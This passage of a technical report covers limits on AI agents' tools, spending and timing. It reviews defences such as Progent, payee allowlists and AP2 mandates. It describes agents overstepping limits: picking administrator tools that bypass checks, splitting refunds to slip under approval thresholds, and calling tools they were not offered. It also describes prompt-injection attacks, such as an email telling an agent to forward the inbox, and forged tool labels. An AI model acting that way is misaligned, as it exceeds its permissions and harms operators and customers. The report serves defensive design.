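2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post to Slack.
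3. The agent finds that the Slack name is "alice", and the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary.

The weakness is that the model updating the rules may read the same hostile email as the agent. Progent reduces this risk by first having the model decide whether an update is needed without seeing the result of the latest tool call. If it decides that one is, it receives the result and proposes new rules.

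A separate program then compares the new rules with the old ones. Let A(P) be the set of calls that rules P allow. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new rules P′ allow nothing that the old ones didn't. This is a narrowing, and it takes effect automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Here it looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones don't. Suppose the old rule allows refunds of up to $200 on order 5512, and the new one allows refunds of up to $150 on any order. The cap has fallen, but the update is still an expansion, because it would allow a $100 refund on order 5513.

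The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement". Its protection depends on how broad the last approved rules were. In step 2 of the example, the approved Slack rule allowed messages to anybody. If hostile text had then supplied the attacker's Slack name instead of the user's, the solver would have accepted the change because it narrowed the rule.

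An operator can also write fixed rules that override the ones the model writes. The shop should write its cap as a fixed rule that forbids refunds above $200. A fixed rule that allows refunds up to $200 would also override the model's rules, so it would allow every such refund, whatever the current task.

### Progent's test results

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a second set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that on both benchmarks, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

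The main tests used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules, so the 39.9% attack success rate is specific to that model. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a rate of only 6.8% without any defence and 0.5% with Progent. An operator with a newer model will probably start from a lower rate and so see a smaller reduction in percentage points.

The main tests also approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. This switched off the protection monotonic confinement is meant to give, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote rules. With only the initial rules, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's request alone, the rate was already down to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, but this assumed an alert reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or add an attacker's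 address. Only 6% of updates needed a decision, which should make careful review more realistic.

Progent, which checks the arguments of tool calls, let through fewer attacks and completed more tasks than a simpler defence in which a model chose the necessary tools before the task began and removed the rest. The simpler defence did worse because it could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. An organisation that knows which tools it installed can exclude the malicious ones by hand, and handwritten rules reduced the rate of successful attacks on ASB to 0%.

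The tests leave out attacks that stay within the task. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because an agent with permission to book hotels can book that one too. They also tried attacks on the model that writes the rules, including text telling it to allow all tools, and these raised the attack success rate only marginally. All these results come from Progent's own developers.

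### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Broad permissions would matter less if models reliably chose the weakest tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needed, and any one of the six could complete the task. The first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error, and a second call to the same tool worked. An agent failed if it used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

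Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anybody can download, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment checks, although it had two other ordinary tools to try.

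Errors cause much of agents' use of over-privileged tools. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026) ran two small Qwen models on the same scenarios without errors, the models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of cases.

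The full rerun by Parkinson and colleagues, with eight models, also showed that the original measure misses many cases. It doesn't count agents that try each ordinary tool once and then use a powerful one, even though a retry would have worked. Kimi K2.5 failed by the original measure in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Using a powerful tool is easier to justify after three errors than after one, but the risk to the operator is the same.

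**Prompting and labels.** Parkinson and colleagues tried two ways to change which tools the models chose. In one, they instructed the models to use the least powerful tool that was sufficient and, after an error, to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. In the other, they labelled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the largest gain in tasks completed without a powerful tool.

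| What the model was given | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary tools and got an error from each. The instruction prevented more switches, probably because it told the model to retry. Using both gave the best results on most models, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks without a powerful tool when they had only the instruction. Claude rarely used powerful tools in any condition. It usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure, which is safe but left most tasks unfinished.

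Labels about response time, in the same format, didn't reduce the problem on any model, so the benefit came from the information about privilege. On the two small Qwen models, most of the benefit remained even when 30% of the privilege labels were random. This helps operators who label tools imperfectly, but it also means that models can follow wrong labels. An attacker who can edit tool descriptions could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

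Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to avoid excessively powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way, and both became much better at refusing. One then chose excessively powerful tools slightly less often (62.5% of cases, down from 68.8%), but the other chose them more often (60.7%, up from 50.4%).

Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first gave models examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalise them for switching early to a powerful one. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on general tests hardly changed. However, in both the training and the test, ordinary tools failed once and then worked. The models may have partly learned to expect that pattern, and real outages are less predictable. Yang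 and colleagues also trained only three small Qwen models, so the gain may differ for larger ones.

None of these methods removed the behaviour in the models most prone to it. In these scenarios, the operator could have prevented it entirely by not offering the powerful tools, since the ordinary tools could do every task.

### Tools that can do almost anything

Several of the powerful tools in these scenarios gave direct access to a database or a server's files. For the task of changing an employee's manager, the ordinary tools worked through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools ran a command on the employee table in SQL, the language most databases use to read and change data. A tool that accepts any SQL command is a single entry on an allowlist, but it permits countless operations. A shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, permits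 even more.

A tool with an ordinary name can have the same fault. Suppose a purchasing agent has a tool called "update supplier", which its operator allows so that the agent can correct phone numbers. The tool also accepts a new bank account number, so an attacker who emails the agent to say that a supplier has changed banks could redirect the next payment. A spending cap on the agent wouldn't prevent this, because the accounts department makes the payment, against a genuine invoice.

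**Narrower tools** are the most direct remedy. The operator can replace "update supplier" with a tool that changes only contact details, and keep bank changes in a tool the agent doesn't have. An agent that answers questions about orders can have a tool that takes a customer number and a date range, instead of open SQL access. Ordinary software then writes the query. But somebody has to build each tool, and the agent can't handle requests that nobody anticipated.

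Even the narrower supplier tool can enable the same fraud if it lets the agent enter a false phone number and staff confirm changes of bank account by ringing the number on file. The operator should either exclude the phone number field from the tool or have staff use a number that the agent can't change.

**Argument checks** keep the broad tool but restrict its use. For the supplier tool, default deny means listing the fields the agent can change, so the check also rejects any field that a later version of the software might add, such as "iban".

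Checking text against a pattern works well for a short list of named fields but badly for commands, because the pattern can't reliably show what a command will do. A rule that allows shell commands beginning with `find`, which searches for files, would also allow `find . -delete`, which deletes everything in the current folder. A rule that allows SQL commands beginning with `SELECT`, which reads data, may let through a second command that deletes a table, if the database accepts two at once. It's safer to connect the SQL tool through a database account that can only read, because the database then blocks the deletion however the model words the command.

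**Sandboxes** suit agents that need a shell, such as coding assistants. A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only the files the task needs, with no passwords and little or no network access. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends running an agent's code in one. The agent can delete every file in the sandbox without harming the original project.

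The work must eventually leave the sandbox, and that step needs its own limit. If a coding assistant works on a copy and can only submit its changes for review, nothing it does in the shell affects the original code unless the changes are approved. But a sandbox gives no protection when the task is to change a live system, because the agent needs access to that system.

### Whether to hide a tool or refuse the call

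An operator who doesn't want an agent to use a tool yet can leave it out of the model's list, or list it and refuse the call. Iyer and Babu favour leaving it out. An agent that is only summarising an email doesn't need to send one, and if the sending tool isn't listed, an instruction hidden in the email can't trigger it. Their method reveals a dangerous tool only when using it is the next step towards the user's goal and a trusted step has supplied the necessary authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient.

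They tested this with a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. When the agent could see all 100 or so tools, every attack succeeded. When it could see only the tools for the next step, chosen without regard to risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With their method, none did. They then repeated the last two conditions with seven commercial and open models, and each gave the same results. This uniformity probably reflects the set-up more than the models, because the test forced the model to pick one of the visible tools wherever the software allowed forcing.

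The experiment also didn't test letting the agent see every tool while a policy engine refused unauthorised calls. That arrangement should stop the same attacks, so the results support limiting dangerous tools but don't show that hiding them is better than refusing calls to them.

Hiding tools also reduces the text needed to describe them. Describing the full set took about 22 times as much text as describing the few tools that Iyer and Babu's method revealed. Hiding tools can also prevent refusals, which are a kind of failed call. In the two studies of tool choice, failed calls led agents to choose more powerful tools, but those failures were temporary errors, and models may react differently to a refusal. Still, a refusal message like Progent's, which suggests trying other tools, is risky if one of those tools is a shell.

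The main drawback of hiding tools is that the model doesn't know what it could do with permission. A refund agent that can't see the refund tool might tell a customer that the shop doesn't give refunds. If the system instead shows the tool and refuses the call, it can tell the model what is missing and record the attempt, which may alert the operator to an attack. Poor settings can also hide tools the agent needs. At one such setting of Iyer and Babu's method, half the tasks that needed a dangerous tool failed because the agent never received it.

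Hiding tools works best when the steps are known in advance. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to calculate a total and then email it. During the calculation, the agent has only the calculator, so nothing it reads at that stage can make it send an email. The refund agent's conversations can turn from a delivery date to a refund at any moment, so it makes more sense to keep the refund tool visible, refuse calls that aren't allowed, and give the agent the reason.

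In both cases, the enforcement point still has to check every call, because models sometimes call tools they weren't offered, and hiding a tool doesn't limit the agent if the tool still works when the model guesses its name. In the rerun by Parkinson and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B called tools it hadn't been offered in 96 of the 544 scenarios, even without any labels or special instructions.

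## Limits on the money an agent can commit

An operator who allows the refund tool still has to decide how much money can go through it. A money limit restricts what an agent can commit, which includes what it pays now and what it obliges the operator to pay later. There are five common types:

- **Per transaction:** the largest single payment, such as the refund agent's $200 cap.
- **Cumulative:** the largest total over a period, such as its $2,000 daily cap.
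- **By payee:** who can receive money, usually as an allowlist of accounts. The shop could allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order.
- **By category:** what the money can buy. A purchasing agent might have $500 a month for office supplies and nothing for travel.
- **Computing cost:** what it costs to run the agent, mainly charges for model calls and paid tools.

Operators usually need several of these limits at once. An agent with only a $200 cap per refund could issue a thousand refunds and lose $200,000. If the only limit is a daily cap, one wrong payment could use up the whole day's allowance. A payee allowlist blocks payments to unlisted recipients, but the agent can still pay a listed supplier ten times what it is owed.

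Category limits are the least precise because card networks assign category codes to merchants, not to individual purchases. An agent restricted to supermarkets can still buy gift cards there. Limiting the goods themselves requires checking the list of items from the checkout.

### The cumulative check

A per-transaction check compares one amount with one cap. A cumulative check also needs a record of earlier payments:

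S + R + a ≤ C

S is the money the agent has spent in the period, R is the money reserved for authorized payments that haven't finished, a is the new amount, and C is the cap. Suppose the refund agent has spent $1,700 today and has $150 reserved. A new $100 refund brings the total to $1,950, so it passes the check. A second $100 refund would bring the total to $2,050, so it fails the check.

*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, states that an agent's accepted payments in one budget period can't exceed the budget, whatever the agent requests. The budget is therefore the most the operator can lose in that period through the payments it covers. This guarantee assumes that each payment is checked against the budget before it becomes final and that no amount is negative. If a tool accepts a refund of −$500, the running total falls and the agent can pay out $500 more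 than the budget allows.

### Splitting one payment into several

Suppose the refund agent proposes a $180 refund on order 5512. This is above the shop's $100 threshold, so the check holds it for approval. The agent then proposes two $90 refunds instead. Each is below the threshold, so both go through without approval. The $2,000 daily cap doesn't stop them either, because they total only $180. A persistent model might do this even without an attacker.

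The remedy is to compare the threshold with the total refunded on the order. The first $90 refund passes, but the second brings the total to $180 and has to wait for approval. The total should cover all refunds since the order was placed, because a daily total would let the agent refund $90 today and $90 tomorrow without approval. It should also include refunds by staff and other agents.

A limit on the total per order doesn't stop a fraudster who places many small orders. A limit per customer would, unless the fraudster opened several accounts, but it would also send more honest customers to approval. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), describes the same weakness. A sequence of valid payments can break the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing, and colluding agents can spread payments across identities so that each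 stays within its own limit. The survey attributes this weakness to authorisation policies in general, which is too broad, since its own classification includes policies with cumulative caps. The shop's daily cap would still limit the loss if a fraudster got around the narrower limits.

### Two payments at the same moment

Suppose the refund agent has spent $1,850 of its $2,000 limit and is handling several conversations at once. It proposes a $100 refund in two of them at the same moment. Both checks read a total of $1,850, calculate a new total of $1,950 and allow the refund, so the real total becomes $2,050. With 20 simultaneous $100 refunds, it would be $3,850.

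The remedy is atomic reservation. The software checks the total and sets the money aside in one indivisible step, so no other request can read the old total in between:

1. The ledger tests whether S + R + 100 ≤ 2,000. If so, it adds $100 to R in the same step. If not, it refuses the request.
2. The payment service sends the refund.
3. If the refund succeeds, the ledger moves the $100 from R to S. If it definitely fails, the ledger removes the $100 from R.

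In a database, the first step can be a single command:

`UPDATE budget SET reserved = reserved + 100 WHERE spent + reserved + 100 <= 2000`

The database applies competing changes to the same row one at a time. The second request therefore finds $1,950 already taken and changes nothing.

Spending limits are difficult to enforce when a payment service doesn't answer. If the ledger releases the reservation, it may count money as available that has already left the account. If the agent retries, it may pay twice. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, treats a timeout as an unknown result, so the software has to find out what happened to the first payment before it sends another.

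An idempotency key makes this safer. It is a unique identifier sent with each payment request, and a service that receives the same key twice returns the first result instead of paying again. In the *APEX* tests, all ten requests with a repeated key got the original result, and the system blocked all 20 attempts to reuse an old payment token. The tests didn't cover two different requests that compete for the same balance.

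Reservations also tie up part of the budget. A $150 refund that waits all afternoon for approval leaves $150 less for other customers, so unused reservations need an expiry time. The ledger should expire a reservation only if the service has not yet sent the payment.

### A cap that resets at midnight

An agent with a daily spending cap can spend twice the cap within minutes, on either side of the reset. For example, a purchasing agent with a $2,000 cap that resets at midnight can spend $2,000 at 23:58 and another $2,000 at 00:01 without exceeding the cap on either day. The guarantee in *APEX* permits this too, because it limits the loss per budget period and the two payments fall in different periods.

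A sliding window solves this by counting everything the agent spent in the 24 hours before each request. At 00:01 the total is still $2,000, so the agent can't spend more until 23:58 the next evening. The software has to store the time and amount of every payment, not just a running total, but this is little extra work for most operators.

A sliding window doesn't stop the agent from spending the whole $2,000 in the first minute. A second cap of, say, $300 an hour would give staff time to notice a fault, though it would also delay legitimate purchases on a busy morning. An operator whose accounts run by calendar month may want a calendar cap for bookkeeping as well as a sliding one for safety.

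### The reservation example in *Provable Authority*

Blackburn and colleagues combine several of these limits in an invented example. Jane, the finance director of Acme Corp, can approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She delegates part of this authority to a purchasing agent, which can pay only approved cloud-services suppliers, up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. The agent can't delegate its authority further.

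The agent receives an invoice for $3,800 from an approved supplier. The system handles it as follows:

1. The agent drafts the exact payment, including the payee, account and amount. Software computes a digest from these details, a short code that changes if any of them changes.
2. A rules engine checks the supplier, the limits and whether Jane's delegation is still valid.
3. The ledger reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance.
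4. A gateway issues a credential that works once, for that digest only.
5. The payment software recomputes the digest from the instruction it is about to send. If the two match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

Later in the month, the agent has committed $20,000 of its $25,000 allowance and proposes two $4,000 payments at the same time. Both are below the $5,000 limit per payment, and either alone would fit within the allowance. The ledger processes them one after the other. The first reservation succeeds and raises the total to $24,000, but the second fails because it would raise the total to $28,000.

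The agent then prepares a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. It can't make this payment itself, so Jane and a second person must approve the same digest. Their approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's own limits unchanged.

The example solves the problem of simultaneous payments but not necessarily the other two. The agent could pay an $8,000 invoice in two parts of $4,000 unless the rules also total payments per invoice. The digest can include a code for the invoice, which would let the system calculate that total. If "per month" means a calendar month, the agent could spend $25,000 on 31 January and another $25,000 on 1 February. Blackburn and colleagues describe a design that their company sells, and they report no test of it. They acknowledge that the design can't stop an authorised person from approving a fraudulent invoice.

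### Pre-trade controls at stockbrokers

Stockbrokers faced a similar problem before language models existed, because a trading program can send thousands of orders before anybody reads one. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. The broker's systems have to reject orders that would push the total past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer whose program sends the orders can't loosen them. An operator likewise needs to prevent an agent from changing its own spending limits.

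The losses at Knight Capital, a US broker, show what can happen without a working cumulative check. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. In 2013, in its first case under the rule, the SEC found that Knight had firm-wide capital thresholds but had not linked its accounts to them, and that its financial risk controls could not stop orders from going out.

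### Payment mandates

A shop can enforce its cap at its own payment service, but a personal agent that buys from many merchants needs a limit that other companies can check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides one. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, version 0.2 came out on 28 April 2026 and added support for payments that an agent makes while the user is absent.

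AP2 records the user's permission in a mandate, a digitally signed document that other parties can verify. An open mandate contains limits for a future purchase, while a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines these limits, among others, for payments:

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The minimum and maximum of one payment, in a given currency |
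| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate |
| Allowed payees | The merchants that can receive money |
| Agent recurrence | How often, and how many times, the agent can reuse the mandate |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest date of a payment |

Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000 as soon as they go on sale:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with these limits. The user approves them on a screen that no language model controls.
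2. When tickets appear, the merchant signs a checkout with the exact seats and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, compares the payment with the limits. The merchant does the same for the tickets.
5. If both checks pass, the payment goes through and the agent receives receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for these checks, even when a company uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

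AP2's budget rule adds the new amount to the total of earlier closed mandates and compares the sum with the maximum. Unlike the formula above, it has no term for reserved money, so two simultaneous requests could both pass even if together they exceed the maximum. AP2 instead forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. This protection is weak because it depends on the agent's compliance, and the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider should reserve the money instead.

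Security researchers have reached similar conclusions about AP2. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) requires verifiers to accept each closed mandate only once, and to let an open mandate be reused only while every cumulative limit still holds. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes additional checks at the time of payment to catch mandates that an attacker has reused or moved to a different context.

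Two other problems could make an AP2 budget ineffective. If a mandate allows cards from two credential providers, each provider may count only its own payments, and the user could lose twice the budget. The documentation is also inconsistent about units, because it defines the amount range in cents but gives a maximum of 100.50 in one example and a budget of 1000.00 in another. Software that confuses dollars with cents would enforce a cap 100 times too high or too low.

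**Visa, Mastercard and Stripe** address different parts of the problem:

- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, as Blackburn and colleagues describe it, authenticates agents to merchants. It helps a merchant tell a known agent from an impostor but doesn't limit what the agent spends. Visa's separate Intelligent Commerce programme, announced in April 2025, lets the cardholder set spending limits.
- Mastercard Agent Pay gives an agent a token that stands in for the card number, with constraints that the cardholder has delegated. The network authorises each payment separately. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues consider this a poor fit for frequent small payments because of the repeated overhead. For an operator who wants a cap, however, it means that every payment passes a point where somebody can enforce one.
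- Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises how an agent checks out. The payment token that Stripe introduced with it in 2025 works only for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. Stripe also has a Machine Payments Protocol, in which an online service gives an agent access once it has paid.

A token with a maximum amount limits each transaction, not total spending. An agent with ten $100 tokens can still spend $1,000, so whoever issues the tokens has to track the total across them.

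### Testing a payee allowlist

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tests a payee allowlist on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo. A gateway, running on a different machine from the agent, refuses payments to any account that isn't on a list of known payees. The list deliberately left out an attacker's account that resembled a real one. The paper compares the gateway with no defence and with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Each condition had 20 test cases, each pairing a user's task with a planted attack.

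| Model | Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Payee allowlist | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Payee allowlist | 0% | 80% | 40% |

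Both models are recent and resisted every attack without help, so the allowlist couldn't lower their attack success rate. It reduced the share of legitimate tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a first payment to a new payee. Kodathala says the gateway made the agents less useful overall on this test.

The test is too small to estimate either rate. With no successes in 20 independent attempts, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The drop in completed tasks is based on even fewer cases. One blocked payment can lower the rate by 20 percentage points only if there were five tasks, so the 20 pairs probably combined five tasks with four attacks. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 72%. Fable 5's task completion also fell to 80% with spotlighting, which doesn't block payments.

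The test does show that an allowlist fails by blocking legitimate new payees, such as a new plumber, along with thieves. How much this matters depends on the agent's job. An agent that pays the same 30 suppliers every month would rarely need to pay someone new, while one that pays freelancers might need to every day. The operator can send first payments to a person for approval instead of blocking them.

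The gateway also blocked seven calls that would have helped an attacker, including payments, changes to scheduled payments and two password changes. This is some evidence that the models didn't fully resist the attacks, although no attack succeeded without the gateway. The models may have made these calls only in the runs with the gateway, or the calls may have fallen short of the attacker's full goal. Either way, the changes to scheduled payments show that an allowlist has to apply when an agent edits a payment as well as when it creates one. The allowlist should also match account numbers, since an attacker can copy a supplier's name.

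### The agent's own computing cost

An agent can run up a large bill even if it pays only suppliers on the company's list. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text of about a word or less, and an agent's model usually receives its whole context again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then n steps require the model to process 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. Ten steps take 55,000 tokens, but a hundred take 5,050,000, about 92 times as many. Discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in cost but don't remove it.

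AWS's *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent loop, each task and each day. The cycle budget catches a single runaway loop, the task budget catches a task that takes far too many steps, and the daily budget catches steady overuse. AWS recommends that software outside the agent's loop check these budgets before each call, because an alert afterwards comes too late to save the money. It also recommends capping the number of tool calls, since each one can cost money and adds its result to the context.

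The cumulative formula works here too, but nobody knows the cost of a model call in advance, because it depends on the length of the answer. The software can reserve enough money for the longest answer it allows and release the unused money afterwards. If the agent can start sub-agents, their calls have to count towards the same budget.

Spending limits also need to count refused calls, because the operator pays for the model to produce them. Kodathala's gateway leaves them out of its limits on how often an agent can use a tool, which is sensible there because an attacker could otherwise use up the allowance with calls that never run.

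When the money runs out, the software can slow the agent down or stop it. AWS recommends slowing it when overall use is high and stopping individual sessions that have gone wrong. A sudden stop can do damage. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one, the customer has neither. It is safer to stop between tasks where possible, or to keep a small reserve for finishing or undoing the current change.

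### Commitments that are not payments

A limit on payments misses obligations that cost little or nothing on the first day. A purchasing agent with a $100 cap could accept any of these:

- A $30 monthly subscription with a 12-month minimum, which commits $360.
- A free trial that turns into a $1,200 annual plan unless somebody cancels it.
- A cloud server at $4 an hour, which costs $2,880 if it runs for 30 days.
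- A supply contract with no payment until delivery.

When the agent accepts a commitment, the check should count the full amount that the operator can no longer avoid. For the subscription, that is $360, not $30. If the agent can cancel at any time, the amount is one month's fee, but somebody has to remember to cancel. An AP2 mandate can limit a recurring payment to, for example, one payment a month and 12 in total, so the user's liability under the mandate ends even if the merchant's terms have no end date.

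Some commitments have no maximum cost. The cost of a server depends on how long it runs, and a contract may include penalties that nobody can calculate in advance. A spending cap can't be applied to an unknown amount, so the operator should either limit the cost another way, such as with an automatic shutdown at the cloud provider, or require approval.

An operator can also assign such actions a price. In 2013, Farzad Salim and colleagues proposed budget-aware role-based access control, in which each permission has a cost and each user has a limited budget. Users can obtain permissions outside their normal role if they consider them necessary, but their budget limits how much they can misuse them. An operator could similarly give an agent 100 points a week and charge 40 for accepting a contract. However, the prices are guesses, and a single bad contract may lose far more money than the operator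 assumed when setting the price at 40 points.

Promises made in ordinary text are the hardest commitments to limit. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. A payment cap could not have prevented this, because the chatbot paid nothing. The refund agent could make a similar mistake by telling a customer that a $500 refund is on its way. The shop can reduce this risk by having ordinary software write any sentence that states a refund amount, using the figure the payment service has confirmed.

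## Limits on when and for how long an agent can act

Spending caps leave open when an agent can spend. The refund agent works from 08:00 to 20:00, but operating hours are only one of four limits on time:

- **Operating hours:** the recurring periods in which the agent can act.
- **Validity period:** the dates between which a grant of authority counts. The shop might let the agent arrange exchanges from 1 to 24 December only.
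- **Maximum run:** how long the agent can work before a person has to look at what it has done, such as 30 minutes.
- **Freeze:** a temporary stop that somebody imposes for a reason no timetable could foresee, such as a fault at the payment service.

An agent can be within one of these limits but outside another. At 14:00 on 27 December, for example, the refund agent is within its permitted hours, but its permission to arrange exchanges has expired.

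### Switching roles on and off

The formal model for such limits is older than language models. Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, in *TRBAC* (2001), extended role-based access control, in which an organisation gives permissions to roles such as "nurse" and a user gets them by activating the role. Their definition of a user already included autonomous agents. Temporal role-based access control (TRBAC) switches whole roles on and off in three ways:

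- **Periodic events** follow a calendar. A role for part-time staff is on from 09:00 to 13:00 on working days.
- **Triggers** follow other roles. When the role for a doctor on night duty comes on, so does the role for a nurse on night duty. A trigger can include a delay, so the role for trainee nurses comes on two hours after the one for day nurses, who have urgent work to do first.
- **Run-time requests** come from a security officer, who can switch a role off immediately, for everybody or for one user.

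Every event has a priority. If two events conflict, the one with the higher priority wins, and if their priorities are equal, switching off wins. Run-time requests have the top priority by default, which no periodic event or trigger can have. Once the system has settled any conflicts, it updates the set of available roles:

roles(t + 1) = (roles(t) ∪ switched on) \ switched off

The backslash means that the system removes the roles on its right from the set on its left.

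Triggers can contradict each other. One trigger might switch role S off when role R comes on, while another switches R off when S comes on. If both roles come on together, the outcome depends on which trigger runs first. Bertino and colleagues give a test that finds such loops, so the system can reject the rules before anyone relies on them.

*A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005) added limits on how long a user can hold or use a role. It distinguishes an enabled role, which users can activate, from an active one, which somebody is using. An organisation can set the dates when a user holds a role, the length of each activation and the total time across activations. A part-time employee might get two hours of active time per session. Disabling a role ends any use in progress.

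### A business-hours rule and the clock change

AWS's policy engine for agents uses Cedar, an open-source policy language. The rule below allows refunds during New York business hours in summer. It is adapted, with shortened names, from an example in AWS's *時間型政策支援* (the Chinese edition of its guide to time-based rules).

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  duration("13h") <= context.system.now.toTime() &&
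  context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("21h")
};
```

The engine supplies the current time as `context.system.now`, and `toTime()` converts it to the time since midnight. A refund at 21:01 matches no permit rule, so the engine denies it by default.

The hours are 13 and 21 because AWS accepts only UTC, the world's reference time, and tells operators to convert local time before they write the rule. New York is four hours behind UTC in summer, so 09:00 to 17:00 there is 13:00 to 21:00 UTC. From November to March it is five hours behind, so the same rule allows refunds from 08:00 to 16:00 local time. The agent can then issue refunds for an hour before the staff arrive but can't issue any in their last hour. The system reports no error, so the shop may find out only when customers complain.

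The refund agent's own hours cause a worse problem in winter, when 08:00 to 20:00 in New York is 13:00 to 01:00 UTC, which crosses midnight. A rule that requires the time to be after 13:00 *and* before 01:00 can never be met, so the agent could not issue any refunds. The rule needs "or" instead of "and".

Time zones are missing from Cedar by design. According to Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024), the language's developers want to prove mathematically what a set of rules allows, and time-zone rules are complex and change often. Leaving them out makes a rule easier to analyse but easier to get wrong. There are three ways to get local hours right:

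- **Two dated rules.** AWS lets a rule combine a range of dates with daily hours, so an operator can write one rule for summer and one for winter. Somebody has to update the dates every year.
- **An offset from the application.** Cedar can shift the time by an amount that the surrounding software supplies. That software then has to handle the clock change, and the offset mustn't come from the model.
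- **An engine with time zones.** Open Policy Agent supports them. So does the policy language of Turnkey, which sells software for signing transactions. One of its examples opens a window at 9:00 Eastern time on weekdays and holds it open for eight hours.

The third is the best choice for most shops, because a named time zone already includes the dates of the clock changes.

### Checking at the start or at every call

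Software can check the timetable either once, when a job starts, or before every tool call. Waxell's *Time-of-Day Gating Policy*, which documents a commercial product for controlling agents, describes a default check at the start and optional checks during the run. AWS's engine evaluates every tool call. The choice matters in three cases, which assume a closing time of 17:00.

| Case | Check at the start only | Check at every call |
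|---|---|---|
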